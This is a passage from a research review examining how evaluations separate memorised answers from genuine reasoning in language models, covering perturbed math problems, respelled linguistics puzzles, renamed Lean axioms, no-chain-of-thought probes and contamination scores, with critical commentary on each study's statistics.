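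The students were told to make the hard versions require harder skills, and Hao and colleagues object that this confounds difficulty with the kind of change. The last column is cleaner evidence, but it is small.

A model can also repeat the old method and get a new wrong answer, which the last column misses. *MATH-Perturb* checked for this by hand in 20 errors per model, taken from problems where the model had solved an easier version. It attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. With only 20 errors, the true share for o1-mini could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 65%. If 40% is right, memorisation explains roughly half of o1-mini's drop in accuracy between the simple and the hard changes.

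Deciding that an error came from memory takes some judgement. In one problem, three of ten people at a round table give a presentation, and the chance that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, they present in a fixed order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original condition and answered 1/12. The researchers count that as memorisation, but someone who had never seen the original could easily overlook the middle-seat requirement too. Even on this problem, which Claude failed in half of 20 attempts, the researchers attributed only 30% of the failures to memory.

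A more convincing example starts with the problem of finding all integers n for which ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. The only solution is 5. In the hard version, the equation is ⌊n²/9⌋ − ⌊n/3⌋² = 2, and the task is to find the *smallest* n, which is 10. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini gave both 10 and 13. It solved the new equation correctly but listed every solution, as the original problem asked. The example also shows that a hard change doesn't always break the method. The original solution treats even and odd numbers separately, and the new one can do the same with the three possible remainders after division by three.

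If memory of the originals caused most of the failures, accuracy should fall more on problems from MATH's training set than on those from its test set. The results are mixed. From the original to the hard version, GPT-4o lost about 31 points on the training problems and 23 on the test problems, and Llama 3.1 8B lost about 34 and 16. But o1-mini lost more on the test problems (about 17 points, against 15 on the training problems), as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet (about 28 against 24). The comparison is weak because both sets have been public since 2021, and models may well have seen both.

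When the researchers put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, o1-mini solved 24 hard versions it had previously failed, and failed 24 it had previously solved. They take the new failures as a sign that the original solution misled the model. Some of the changes in both directions must be due to chance, though, because o1-mini's answers to the same question vary between attempts.

All of these models are old now, and the source material is easy for newer ones. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for 500 of the MATH problems, stopped testing new models because scores had levelled off, with the best at 96.4%. *RIDE* (2025) offers a rough comparison for somewhat newer models. It rewrote AIME problems to make them harder, and GPT-5 fell from 93.3% to 86.7%, a difference of two questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 90%. But these rewrites were designed to make the problems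 harder in general, so a steady score on them doesn't show that a model would avoid using a remembered solution on a problem changed to make that solution fail.

*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) sorts alterations like these into three levels. *Observe* is the original question. *Mutate* changes its numbers or adds irrelevant facts but keeps the reasoning the same. *Imagine* adds a statement that revises something said earlier, such as a new assumption about one of the quantities. For school word problems, Xu and colleagues turned each question into a short program, changed the program and ran it to get the new answer. Most models lost about 10% of their accuracy when the numbers changed, and more at the imagine level. Extra length doesn't explain the larger drop, because models did worse on three-step imagine problems than on seven-step originals. However, lower accuracy doesn't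 show whether the wrong answers were remembered ones.

### Typing errors, riddle conventions and unclear questions

A model may ignore a changed word because it assumes the word is a mistake. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports cases of this. In one, the prompt explicitly stated that the question was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but the model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In another, a model changed "permanently infertile" rabbits to temporarily infertile ones, which restored the familiar problem about Fibonacci numbers.

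Jang and colleagues also had a model check whether the early reasoning took account of the changed condition. On altered AIME problems, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, took account of it in 82% of attempts and got 49% of those right. Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model, did so in 76% and got 59% of those right. These results show that many failures come after the model has read the condition correctly. The margins of error overlap, so the lower score doesn't mean reasoning models are worse.

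The typing-error explanation is compatible with retrieval, since a model can treat a change as a typo only if it recognises the original problem. But if the explanation is correct, a wrong answer doesn't show that the model couldn't have solved the altered problem. Assuming a typo might even be helpful when a user has miscopied a famous puzzle.

Another possibility is that the models were following a convention. Questions that sound like riddles usually have a trick, so it is reasonable to look for one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that this makes no difference, because the model still isn't checking whether the content calls for a trick. But it matters for telling retrieval from reframing, because a model could follow the convention without remembering any particular riddle. A general habit of looking for tricks wouldn't explain the recall results, though, in which models did worse on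 the partners of the riddles they remembered best.

The comparison with people is less helpful than it looks. Each person saw three genuine and three altered riddles in one sitting and so could notice that some were straightforward, while the models saw every item alone. The researchers also excluded responses from people who already knew the riddle, so their participants, unlike the models, had no remembered answer to repeat. In the water-jug experiment, practising one method was enough to mislead people too. A fairer comparison would use people who know the genuine riddles by heart.

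Some altered items are also unclear. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and reworded an item whenever a model found a valid answer they hadn't intended. They rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to narrow the possible answers, for instance by offering a choice of three. The permissive answer key in *The Riddle Riddle* serves a similar purpose. Ambiguity probably accounts for some of the errors, but people scored 80.5% on the same items. It also doesn't explain why models give the original riddle's answer when that answer clearly contradicts the text, such as three people for four fish.

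### What a correct answer shows

A model that passes one of these tests has detected the change and acted on it, rather than simply repeating a remembered answer. But passing doesn't show that the model reframed the problem, because a solver could get all the altered riddles right by taking them literally, without forming a new representation. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both versions, but it could have remembered the answers to the genuine riddles and read the altered ones carefully.

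The hard problems in *MATH-Perturb* are more demanding because the solver usually has to find a different method, but that method may also come from memory. The students often made a problem harder by choosing numbers too large for brute force, so that the solver needs a general formula or a deeper theorem. A model trained on a lot of text may have memorised both.

These tests also become less reliable once they are published. Fascendini and colleagues printed all 30 pairs with their answers, so a later model may have memorised the altered riddles as well as the originals.

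## Proofs and language puzzles with every familiar name removed

PutnamGAP's renamed problems change the variable names, but the solver can still see that a problem is about, say, determinants or infinite series. Two other tests disguise a whole subject. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) disguises arithmetic, and *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disguises human languages. Both tests remove the familiar names, but the steps of the original solution still work.

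### Arithmetic under random names

Li started from the Natural Number Game, a tutorial for Lean in which the player proves basic facts about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. According to *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (2025), the game has 79 levels and uses its own definition of these numbers. The player therefore builds arithmetic from a few rules instead of looking up facts in Lean's library.

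The first rule of addition is that a + 0 = a, and the second is that adding the number after b to a gives the number after a + b. The task in one early level is to prove that 0 + n = n, which the first rule doesn't cover because the 0 is on the left. Li's program replaces the names in these statements with random strings. The new names below are only an illustration.

| | Original | After renaming |
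|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 0 | kTu |
| The number after n | succ n | mZe n |
| Operation | a + b | Rwo a b |
| First rule | a + 0 = a | Rwo a kTu = a |
| Second rule | a + succ b = succ (a + b) | Rwo a (mZe b) = mZe (Rwo a b) |
| Theorem to prove | 0 + n = n | Rwo kTu n = n |

The proof works by induction in either column. If n is kTu, the theorem is a case of the first rule. The second rule turns Rwo kTu (mZe n) into mZe (Rwo kTu n). If the theorem holds for n, this equals mZe n, so the theorem also holds for the next number.

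The test has 68 theorems about addition, multiplication, powers, inequalities and simple logic. Li made six versions with increasing amounts of noise in the names. A program replaced each character with a probability of 0%, about 2%, 10%, 28% and 57%, and 100% in the six versions respectively, and also inserted and deleted some characters. The prompt gave each model the renamed definitions, the earlier theorems and the proof commands it could use. The model wrote a plan in words and then a proof in Lean, which Lean checked. Each of the five models attempted every theorem five times at each noise level.

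Li shows the success rates and response times in graphs and gives numbers only for the statistical tests. These numbers are p-values, each the probability of differences at least this large between the six versions if renaming had no effect.

| Model | Li's category | p-value for accuracy | p-value for response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 0.024 | 0.0004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
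| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 0.086 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.157 | below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Mathematics, with reasoning | 0.308 | below 0.0001 |

All five models took longer on the renamed theorems, but accuracy fell significantly only for the two general models. Li concludes that these two rely on the meaning of the names and that the other three can work from the logical structure alone.

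The evidence for that split is weaker than it sounds. A p-value above the usual 0.05 doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same, and GPT-5's is not far above it. The test also checks only whether the six averages differ, ignoring the order of the noise levels, so it can easily miss a small but steady decline. The decline may not be steady, though, because Li noticed that half-scrambled names sometimes hurt accuracy more than fully random ones, possibly because a name that still looks a little like "add" misleads a model more than a meaningless one.

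Li thinks the responses were slower because the models had to search harder or rebuild the context for themselves. That may be right, but a random string usually breaks into more tokens than a common word such as "add", so the model has more to read and write even if it follows the same proof. Response times also include any delays on the company's servers. Li's method includes the length of the written plans as a measure, which might have helped to separate these causes, but the paper reports no results for it.

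### Language puzzles in a new spelling

Khouja and colleagues took 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical puzzle lists words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations. The solver works out the language's rules and uses them to translate something new. A model that already knows the language can skip the deduction, so the researchers respelled the words, making up to six new versions of each puzzle. They also replaced the language's name with "Language X" and removed clues about where people speak it.

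Swapping letters at random would ruin many of the puzzles. One of them is about the Turkish ending that means "without", like "-less" in English. It is *-siz* after e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı. The solver needs to be able to notice that the ending's vowel matches the one before it in lip and tongue position. Khouja and colleagues therefore replaced the vowels in pairs. In a version on the *LingOly* page of Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluation code, *sonsuz* (endless) becomes *pölpüb* and *parasız* (cashless) becomes *semepib*. Here o and u have become ö and ü, and a and ı have become e and i, so the solver can still find the pattern.

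Specialists wrote respelling rules by hand for each puzzle. Where a puzzle depends on the link between p and b, t and d, or k and g, the rules replace each pair as a unit. They leave loanwords unchanged if they help the solver. In a puzzle on the language Taa, for example, many contestants got started by guessing that *bòkòsè* meant "box". Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the respelled puzzles and found that they could still be solved with the same reasoning.

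The printed Turkish example seems to contain a slip. *İsimsiz* (nameless) becomes *ıpırpıb* and *sütsüz* (without milk) becomes *pıspıb*, so i and ü are both replaced by ı, although every letter should have its own replacement. As a result, the suffix meaning "without" has three forms instead of four. The puzzle can still be solved and may be slightly easier, but it isn't quite the same as the original. One example can't show how common such slips are.

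### Scores before and after respelling

An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected one exactly. The best models scored about 59% on the original puzzles. GPT-5 scored highest on the respelled ones, with 48% overall, 81% on the easiest level and about 31% on the hardest.

The table gives scores for some older models. The first three rows come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, as Inspect Evals recorded it in June 2025. The other rows come from a smaller test of five puzzles from the 2025 competition that were not yet online.

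| Model | Puzzles | Original | Respelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All 82 | 31.4% | 15.6% |
| o3-mini (low effort) | All 82 | 25.0% | 12.2% |
| Phi-4 | All 82 | 18.1% | 11.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | Five unpublished | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Five unpublished | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | Five unpublished | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | Five unpublished | 10% | 8% |

The unpublished puzzles help to separate recall of memorised answers from use of prior knowledge of the language. A model can't have memorised the answers to these puzzles, so a drop in performance after respelling must have some other cause. The model may have been relying on knowledge of the language itself, which it could have picked up from any text. Five puzzles are too few to measure the drop precisely, but all four models did worse after respelling.

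Khouja and colleagues also score each model on only its worst version of every question, which lowers GPT-5's score from 48% to 29%. They take this as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. But some of the fall must be chance, because the worst of several attempts will be below average even if the spelling makes no difference.

All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at such puzzles. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which no model had seen. Members of the official jury graded the answers without knowing which model had written them, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned the equivalent of a gold medal.

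These problems kept their normal spelling but used languages with little written material, such as Iquito and Komnzo. Sánchez and colleagues found that the models' prior knowledge of the languages did not help them significantly. That makes retrieval of the answers very unlikely. The models could still have recalled a method, because they can learn techniques from the same past problems that contestants usually practise on.

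### Why respelling lowers scores

Khouja and colleagues removed the example words and sentences that a solver needs, to test how often a model could answer from its knowledge of the language alone. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, but only 2% of the respelled ones. Llama 3.3 70B got 5% and 3%. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses at digits or single letters. On longer answers, which are hard to guess, GPT-4o's score fell from 7% on the original questions to 1% on the respelled ones. Its correct longer answers on the original questions included a Welsh translation of "A doctor went to Wales".

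Respelling therefore blocks direct translation. But direct translation accounts for only about six points, while GPT-4o lost about 16 on the full puzzles. Knowledge of a language may well be more useful when the examples help the model recall it. The rest of the loss could also be unrelated to knowledge of the language.

Strange spellings may make the puzzles harder for anyone. The researchers tested this on 172 people who spoke only English, giving each person one of six easy puzzles, either in its original form or respelled. Scores averaged 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the respelled versions. The participants are unlikely to have known languages such as Warlpiri or Kabyle, so most of that drop, if it is real, comes from something other than lost knowledge. They may have put in less effort because the words looked odd. English may also have helped a little with the original Umbrian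 puzzle, which included Latin words. The result is uncertain because only half of the participants did better than random guessing.

It is also unclear whether models' scores drop more than people's. The appendix to *LingOly-TOO* gives the models' average drop on these six puzzles as 12.8 points, more than twice the human figure. The main text gives 8.6 points for all models and 5.8 for reasoning models, and the latter is about the same as the human figure. If the main text is right, the reasoning models' drop on these puzzles needs no explanation beyond whatever explains the human one.

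Knowledge of the language does seem to matter on the hardest two levels, where the gap between original and respelled puzzles tends to be larger for languages with more speakers. Some of the largest drops were for Japanese and Finnish (59 points each) and Italian (57). A model's training text contains far more Japanese than Tadaksahak, a small language of Mali, so making the words unrecognisable removes more knowledge that the model could have used. However, the number of speakers is only a rough guide to the amount of training text, since Finnish has fewer speakers than many languages with much less writing online.

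Tokenisation could produce the same pattern. Developers choose tokens from letter sequences that are frequent in ordinary text, so a common ending in a major language may be a single token. After respelling, the same ending can split in different places in different words, and the model has to work out the letters inside each token before it can match the endings. It may also miscopy an unfamiliar word, and one wrong letter makes the whole answer wrong. Either problem could lower its score even if it would have made the same deduction from separate letters. Scores would fall less for small languages, because their words split awkwardly in the original spelling too.

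Khouja and colleagues tested this with Aya 23, a multilingual model, by forcing it to read the puzzle words letter by letter.

| How the model read the words | Original | Respelled | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tokens | 8.7% | 5.0% | 3.7 |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.6 |
| One token per letter | 5.3% | 3.5% | 1.8 |

They conclude that tokens don't explain the gap, because splitting the words up didn't raise the scores. But the gap shrank by half or more, which could mean that tokens were part of the cause. It could also have shrunk because splitting a familiar word into letters makes it harder to recognise, which hides the model's knowledge as well. Aya 23 scored so poorly throughout that the test can't decide between these explanations. It also had little reason to be good at reading single letters, and it produced more unusable answers when it had to.

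A drop in performance after respelling is only moderate evidence that a model was relying on its knowledge of the language, because the changed tokens and odd-looking words probably account for some of the drop.

### Recognising a subject behind its new names

When a model's score doesn't drop, the model may have recognised the original problem despite the new names, as Li acknowledges. The second rule in the table of renamed statements is the standard definition of addition, and anyone who has seen it before can recognise it from the arrangement of the symbols. Lean's own commands, including "induction", also keep their names. A model that recognises addition can write out the proof it remembers and substitute the new names, which would still be retrieval. Planning tests with renamed actions, such as Mystery BlocksWorld, have the same weakness.

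Li reports that no model tried to translate the terms back or mentioned Peano, the mathematician whose axioms the game follows. This is only weak evidence against recognition, because a model can follow a familiar pattern of proof without naming its source, and OpenAI doesn't show users GPT-5's full reasoning.

A model might also succeed by trying one legal step after another, without recognising arithmetic or finding a new way to see the problem. *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* used the same game to compare automatic proof-search tools, partly because the game's statements have fairly short proofs. Renaming should hardly affect a program that searches this way, because it doesn't use the meanings of names. A language model that searches in a similar way would also score about the same after renaming.

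A model could also recognise the language behind a respelled puzzle. Each puzzle is a substitution cipher with English translations, so a reader who knows Turkish can work back from "without milk" to *sütsüz* and decode the rest. The control without examples can't detect this, because it removes the translations that make decoding possible. Khouja and colleagues asked their human participants to name the language, as a check for cheating. Asking models the same question after they had answered would be a simple way to look for recognition, although a model might identify the language without having used that knowledge to solve the puzzle.

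A better test would change the structure as well as the names. Li suggests entirely new systems of axioms, but a small change to the old one might be enough. Suppose the second rule moves two numbers forward instead of one:

Rwo a (mZe b) = mZe (mZe (Rwo a b))

The operation now gives a + 2b, so the order of the numbers and the placement of brackets both matter. Combining a with b and then with c still gives the same result as combining a with c and then with b. For ordinary addition, the usual proof of this swaps and regroups the terms, but neither step is valid under the new rule, so the solver needs a new induction. The new proof is somewhat harder, so a failure alone would not show much. But if a model's rejected proof relied on swapping or regrouping, that would be fairly strong evidence that the model had treated the operation as addition and reproduced the memorised proof.

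## Testing for memorised answers by removing the reasoning

Another kind of test stops a model from working through a problem but leaves the problem recognisable, unlike renaming and respelling, which are meant to disguise it. Language models usually write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought* (CoT), before giving an answer. A model that has to answer at once should fail a question it can solve only step by step, but it may still succeed if it remembers the answer. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test based on this idea, called the Zero-CoT Probe.

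### How the probe works

If a model's weights are public, the tester can write the start of its reply. In this probe, the reply starts with "The final answer is" and an open box, which the model fills in. The tester has to ask for the bare answer if the model runs only on its developer's servers, as GPT-4o does. GPT-4o gave only the answer at least 92% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so at least 98% of the time.

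A correct answer is not enough to show that a model memorised it, because a model can do short calculations internally. Lan and colleagues therefore made a reference version of every question, with a new story and new numbers of about the same size. In one original question, Jack has a 12-inch stack of six books with 80 pages to the inch, so each book has 160 pages on average. In the reference version, Emily has a 15-inch stack of five notebooks with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer is 270. A model that calculates internally should do about equally well on both versions, while a model that has memorised "160" should do better on the original.

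OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the reference versions, and two other models checked them. People then judged 200 of the versions and found 198 accurate and 187 as hard as the originals.

The probe compares the two sets on up to four measures. Two need only the model's output: how often the immediate answer is correct, and how often it matches the answer the model gives after reasoning. The other two use the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, either to its first token or to all of them. A statistical test gives a p-value for the gap between the original and reference sets, which the probe converts into a *Contamination Confidence*:

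B = 1 ÷ (−e × p × ln p)

confidence = B ÷ (B + 1)

B is the largest likelihood ratio in favour of contamination that the p-value can support. A p-value of 0.05 gives a B of about 2.5 and a confidence of 71%, and a p-value of 0.01 gives about 8 and 89%. For p-values above about 0.37, the confidence stays at 50%. The formula assumes even odds of contamination before the test and uses the upper limit of the likelihood ratio, so the real probability of contamination may be lower.

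Lan and colleagues also present the confidence score as a measure of how severe contamination is, but it depends heavily on the number of questions. When they tested one contaminated model, the gap in accuracy was 10 points with both 50 and 1,000 questions, but the confidence score was 58% with 50 questions and 100% with 1,000.

### Models known to have seen the questions

To validate the probe, Lan and colleagues first tested it on two small mathematics models whose developers had disclosed training them on part of MATH and part of GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. As a control they used GSM1K, which imitates GSM8K but came out after both models' training data ended. The table shows how often the models' immediate answers were correct.

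| Model | Questions | Original | Reworded, same numbers | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH (seen) | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH (seen) | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K (seen) | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM1K (unseen) | 16.0% | – | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM1K (unseen) | 23.3% | – | 22.2% |

Both models did much better on the questions they had seen, and they kept much of that advantage when the questions were reworded. There was no clear difference on GSM1K. When Qwen2.5-Math could write out its reasoning, it solved 95.8% of the GSM8K originals and 96.2% of the versions with new numbers. A model can therefore pass an ordinary test with changed numbers even though it has memorised many of the original answers.

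Lan and colleagues also deliberately contaminated models. They trained Qwen2.5-Math on six rewordings of every question in one half of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and held out the other half. The confidence was close to 100% for the first half and between 55% and 64% for the second, depending on the measure. A similar experiment with Qwen3-8B, on questions about physics, chemistry, business and finance, produced a comparable gap.

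Even after this training, Qwen2.5-Math gave correct immediate answers to only about a quarter of the training questions. The probe can therefore detect that a benchmark has leaked, but it can't show whether a particular answer came from memory.

### Results for widely used models

Lan and colleagues then ran the probe on the GSM8K test questions and on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. The last column uses the probability of the whole correct answer. They could not obtain this probability for the GPT models.

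| Model | Benchmark | New numbers | Original | Confidence from accuracy | Confidence from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 53.0% | 55.7% | 86% | – |
| GPT-4o | MATH-500 | 32.9% | 38.0% | 98% | – |
| GPT-5.1 | GSM8K | 53.7% | 54.9% | 55% | – |
| GPT-5.1 | MATH-500 | 37.6% | 39.6% | 55% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K | 28.1% | 29.7% | 62% | over 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH-500 | 32.4% | 34.0% | 52% | over 99% |
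| Qwen3 | GSM8K | 27.1% | 27.8% | 50% | 57% |
| Qwen3 | MATH-500 | 26.0% | 29.4% | 72% | over 99% |

GPT-4o shows signs of contamination on both benchmarks, and GPT-5.1 shows none on either. But accuracy also does not reveal contamination in Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, even though the probabilities there are strong evidence of it. Qwen2.5-Math's gap in accuracy on that benchmark is smaller than GPT-5.1's. GPT-5.1's result is therefore only weak evidence that it had not memorised the questions, and Lan and colleagues draw no conclusion from it about the model's training data.

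### Calculating without writing anything down

The main objection to this kind of test is that models can calculate an answer internally. GPT-5.1 correctly answered more than half of the GSM8K questions with new numbers without written reasoning, and it can hardly have memorised those answers. The reference set allows for this, but the test will become less sensitive as internal calculation improves, because memorising one answer adds little accuracy when a model can calculate the answers to both versions of a question.

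Models are getting better at completing tasks without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long people take to do the tasks that models succeed at in half of their attempts without it. That duration has been doubling roughly once a year. Redwood Research acknowledges that some of the questions test factual recall, so the measurement has the opposite problem to the Zero-CoT Probe.

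Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tried to distinguish internal calculation from memorisation by editing questions. They used 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages and three models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They also cut each model's written reasoning short at various points and asked for the answer. With no written reasoning, the largest model was right on its first attempt about 20% of the time in English, French and Chinese. On AIME problems, correct early answers largely disappeared. This could be because AIME problems take more steps to calculate internally, or because the models had memorised fewer AIME answers.

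For the editing test, Liu and colleagues kept the GSM8K questions that a model had answered correctly without reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. They then changed one number in each question, which was meant to change the answer. In English, the three models gave the old answer to 27% to 32% of the edited questions without reasoning, and to 16% to 25% when they could reason first. These figures overstate the role of memory, because about a tenth of the edits mistakenly left the answer unchanged. When Liu and colleagues reworded the questions but kept the numbers, the models answered 70% to 86% of them correctly without reasoning.

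They conclude that the models mostly calculate. But they report only how often the models gave the old answer, not how often the new answer was correct, and a model that was guessing would also stop giving the old answer. The result for the reworded questions doesn't rule out memory either, since Lan and colleagues found that models often still give remembered answers when questions are reworded.

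Accuracy on questions with new numbers is more helpful. Without reasoning first, Qwen2.5-Math solved 31% of the MATH problems it had trained on when their numbers were changed. This is a rough estimate of how many it can calculate internally. It solved another 18% with the original numbers, presumably from memory.

### Scores based on how predictable the text is

Another type of test measures how well the model predicts the text of a benchmark, without asking it for an answer. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) calculate the average log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of one item, first with the item alone and then with another item from the same benchmark in front of it. If the benchmark is unfamiliar, the extra item shows the model what the text is like, so its predictions usually improve. If the model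 trained on the benchmark, the extra item adds little and may disrupt its recall. The contamination score is the percentage of items for which the predictions get worse.

A score of 46% therefore doesn't mean that a model has memorised 46% of the questions. On models with published training data, the score separated seen datasets from unseen ones almost perfectly. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score as a warning sign if it is above 80% or far out of line with other models' scores. Even a high score doesn't prove that the benchmark itself was in the training data, because training on closely related text can also raise the score.

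*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) applied this score to four small open models and to Pythia-1.4B, an older model whose training data predates both MATH and GSM8K.

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | GSM8K with redefined operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-3B | 70.8% | 78.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.2% | 34.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9% | 28.2% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26.3% | 21.2% | 0% |
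| Pythia-1.4B | 14.9% | 1.3% | 0% |

None of these scores is above 80%, but the newer models all score well above Pythia. This suggests that their training data included the benchmarks or similar text. Pythia isn't a perfect baseline, because it also differs from the others in size and training, and its training data may include some of the older competition problems in MATH.

Senatorov and colleagues go further and say that models can solve much of MATH by recall. The score can't show this, because a model may have memorised the text of a question without its answer. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. Three older models could reproduce the answer options for about 7% of the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. They were on average 47% less accurate on those questions than on the rest, although the questions seemed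 relatively easy.

For the last column, Senatorov and colleagues kept the GSM8K stories and numbers but redefined the arithmetic operators. For example, a + b might mean a + b − 2, so 3 + 4 makes 5. They argue from the drop to 0% that only memorised text can explain the original scores. But the stories didn't change, so a model that had memorised them should still find them familiar. The drop more likely happened because every item now includes definitions in a standard form. Once the model has seen one set of definitions, it can predict the next much more easily, whatever it remembers of the story. This fits the finding that the extra item greatly improved every model's predictions.

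Senatorov and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write its solution as a series of steps that a computer can run, and then to state an answer. On these altered questions, running the steps under the new definitions gave the correct result for 44.3%. The stated answer was correct for only 0.2% and matched the original GSM8K answer for 42.0%.

Senatorov and colleagues see this as memorisation, but a model that ignored the new definitions and did ordinary arithmetic with the same numbers would also get the original answer. Qwen3-4B seems able to do this. Trained in the same way, it stated the correct answer 67.6% of the time on iGSM, a set of computer-generated problems for which its contamination score was 0%. Changing the numbers as well as the operators would help separate the two explanations, because ordinary arithmetic would no longer give the original answer.

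### Questions from before and after the training cutoff

A model's training data ends at a *cutoff* date, so it can't have memorised the answer to a question that first appeared later. If accuracy drops for questions written after the cutoff, memory may have raised the earlier scores. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) found that many models scored 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 AIME than their results on the 2025 contest would predict. But a new contest can contain old problems, and eight of the 2025 questions were already online in a similar form. Testers can reduce this risk by using unpublished problems.

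In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) examined how much such comparisons depend on how testers write the questions. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period and had o4-mini turn theorems from some of them into 1,643 questions that take several steps to solve. They tested eight models from four developers, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025.

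Average accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points after the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues also blanked out important terms in abstracts from the same collection of papers and had the models fill them in. On this test, however, three of the models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on the later papers, though drops this small could be due to chance. On abstracts from an earlier study, three other models dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

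A similar effect appeared on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Earlier researchers had reported a clear drop in models' accuracy on problems published after their training cutoff. When o4-mini rewrote the problems so that the same programs still solved them, the drop largely disappeared.

Rewriting a question may make its source harder for a model to recall. To check this, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 papers known to be in the training data of the model OLMo 2. They tested the model on fill-in-the-blank and generated questions about each paper, then estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the generated ones. A steady score before and after the training cutoff therefore doesn't show that a model had never seen the source material.

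Changes in difficulty can also hide the effect of memory or imitate it. The models did better on questions from after their cutoffs, which memory can't explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the later papers may have contained more trivial results. If that made the later questions easier, it could have hidden an advantage from memory on the earlier ones. Harder questions would lower scores after the cutoff even if the model had memorised nothing.

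*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published findings, checks for memorisation by comparing tasks of similar difficulty from before and after the model's cutoff. An agent using GPT-5 scored 61.8 on the earlier easy tasks and 61.6 on the later ones. On hard tasks, it scored 18.2 on the earlier ones and 22.5 on the later ones. But with only 40 tasks split into six groups, the test could easily miss a moderate advantage from memory.

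Comparing two models with different training cutoffs on the same questions would be better, because the difficulty would be the same for both. Memory should then increase the newer model's lead mainly on questions that appeared between the two cutoffs.

### Remembered methods

All of these tests check for remembered answers or familiar text, so a model that remembers a method can pass them. Lan and colleagues accept this as part of their design. If a model trains on questions about a³ and others about b⁴, and can then solve an unseen question that combines the two calculations, they count this as learning to solve the problem and want the probe to report no contamination. This makes sense for checking whether a benchmark score is inflated, but the model may still be using a method it learned from worked examples.

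Removing the written reasoning doesn't help to show whether a model recalled a reframing or came up with it. A model that knows the colouring argument from domino problems would probably need several written steps to apply it to the knight's tour. Without them it would fail, and so would a model that could have come up with the argument itself. A contamination score has a similar limitation, because the text of a new problem can be unfamiliar even when a famous theorem solves it. Using a problem written after the training cutoff rules out a memorised solution to that problem, but the theorem needed to solve it may have been in textbooks long before.

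## Looking for restructuring in written reasoning and internal activity

When a model might have memorised a correct answer, testers can examine how it reached that answer. A change in how the model represents the problem might show up in its written reasoning or its internal activity.

### Models that write "wait" and change course

DeepSeek-R1 and similar models sometimes interrupt their written reasoning with "wait" and try something else, which some researchers call an "aha moment". In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million written solutions to find out whether such moments improve accuracy. They used the MATH-500 problems, 500 boards of Rush Hour (a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way) and 130 cryptic crossword clues. Cryptic clues suit the question because their obvious reading is misleading. For example,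 "Shoe liner at home on fish" gives INSOLE, since "at home" means "in" and a sole is a fish.

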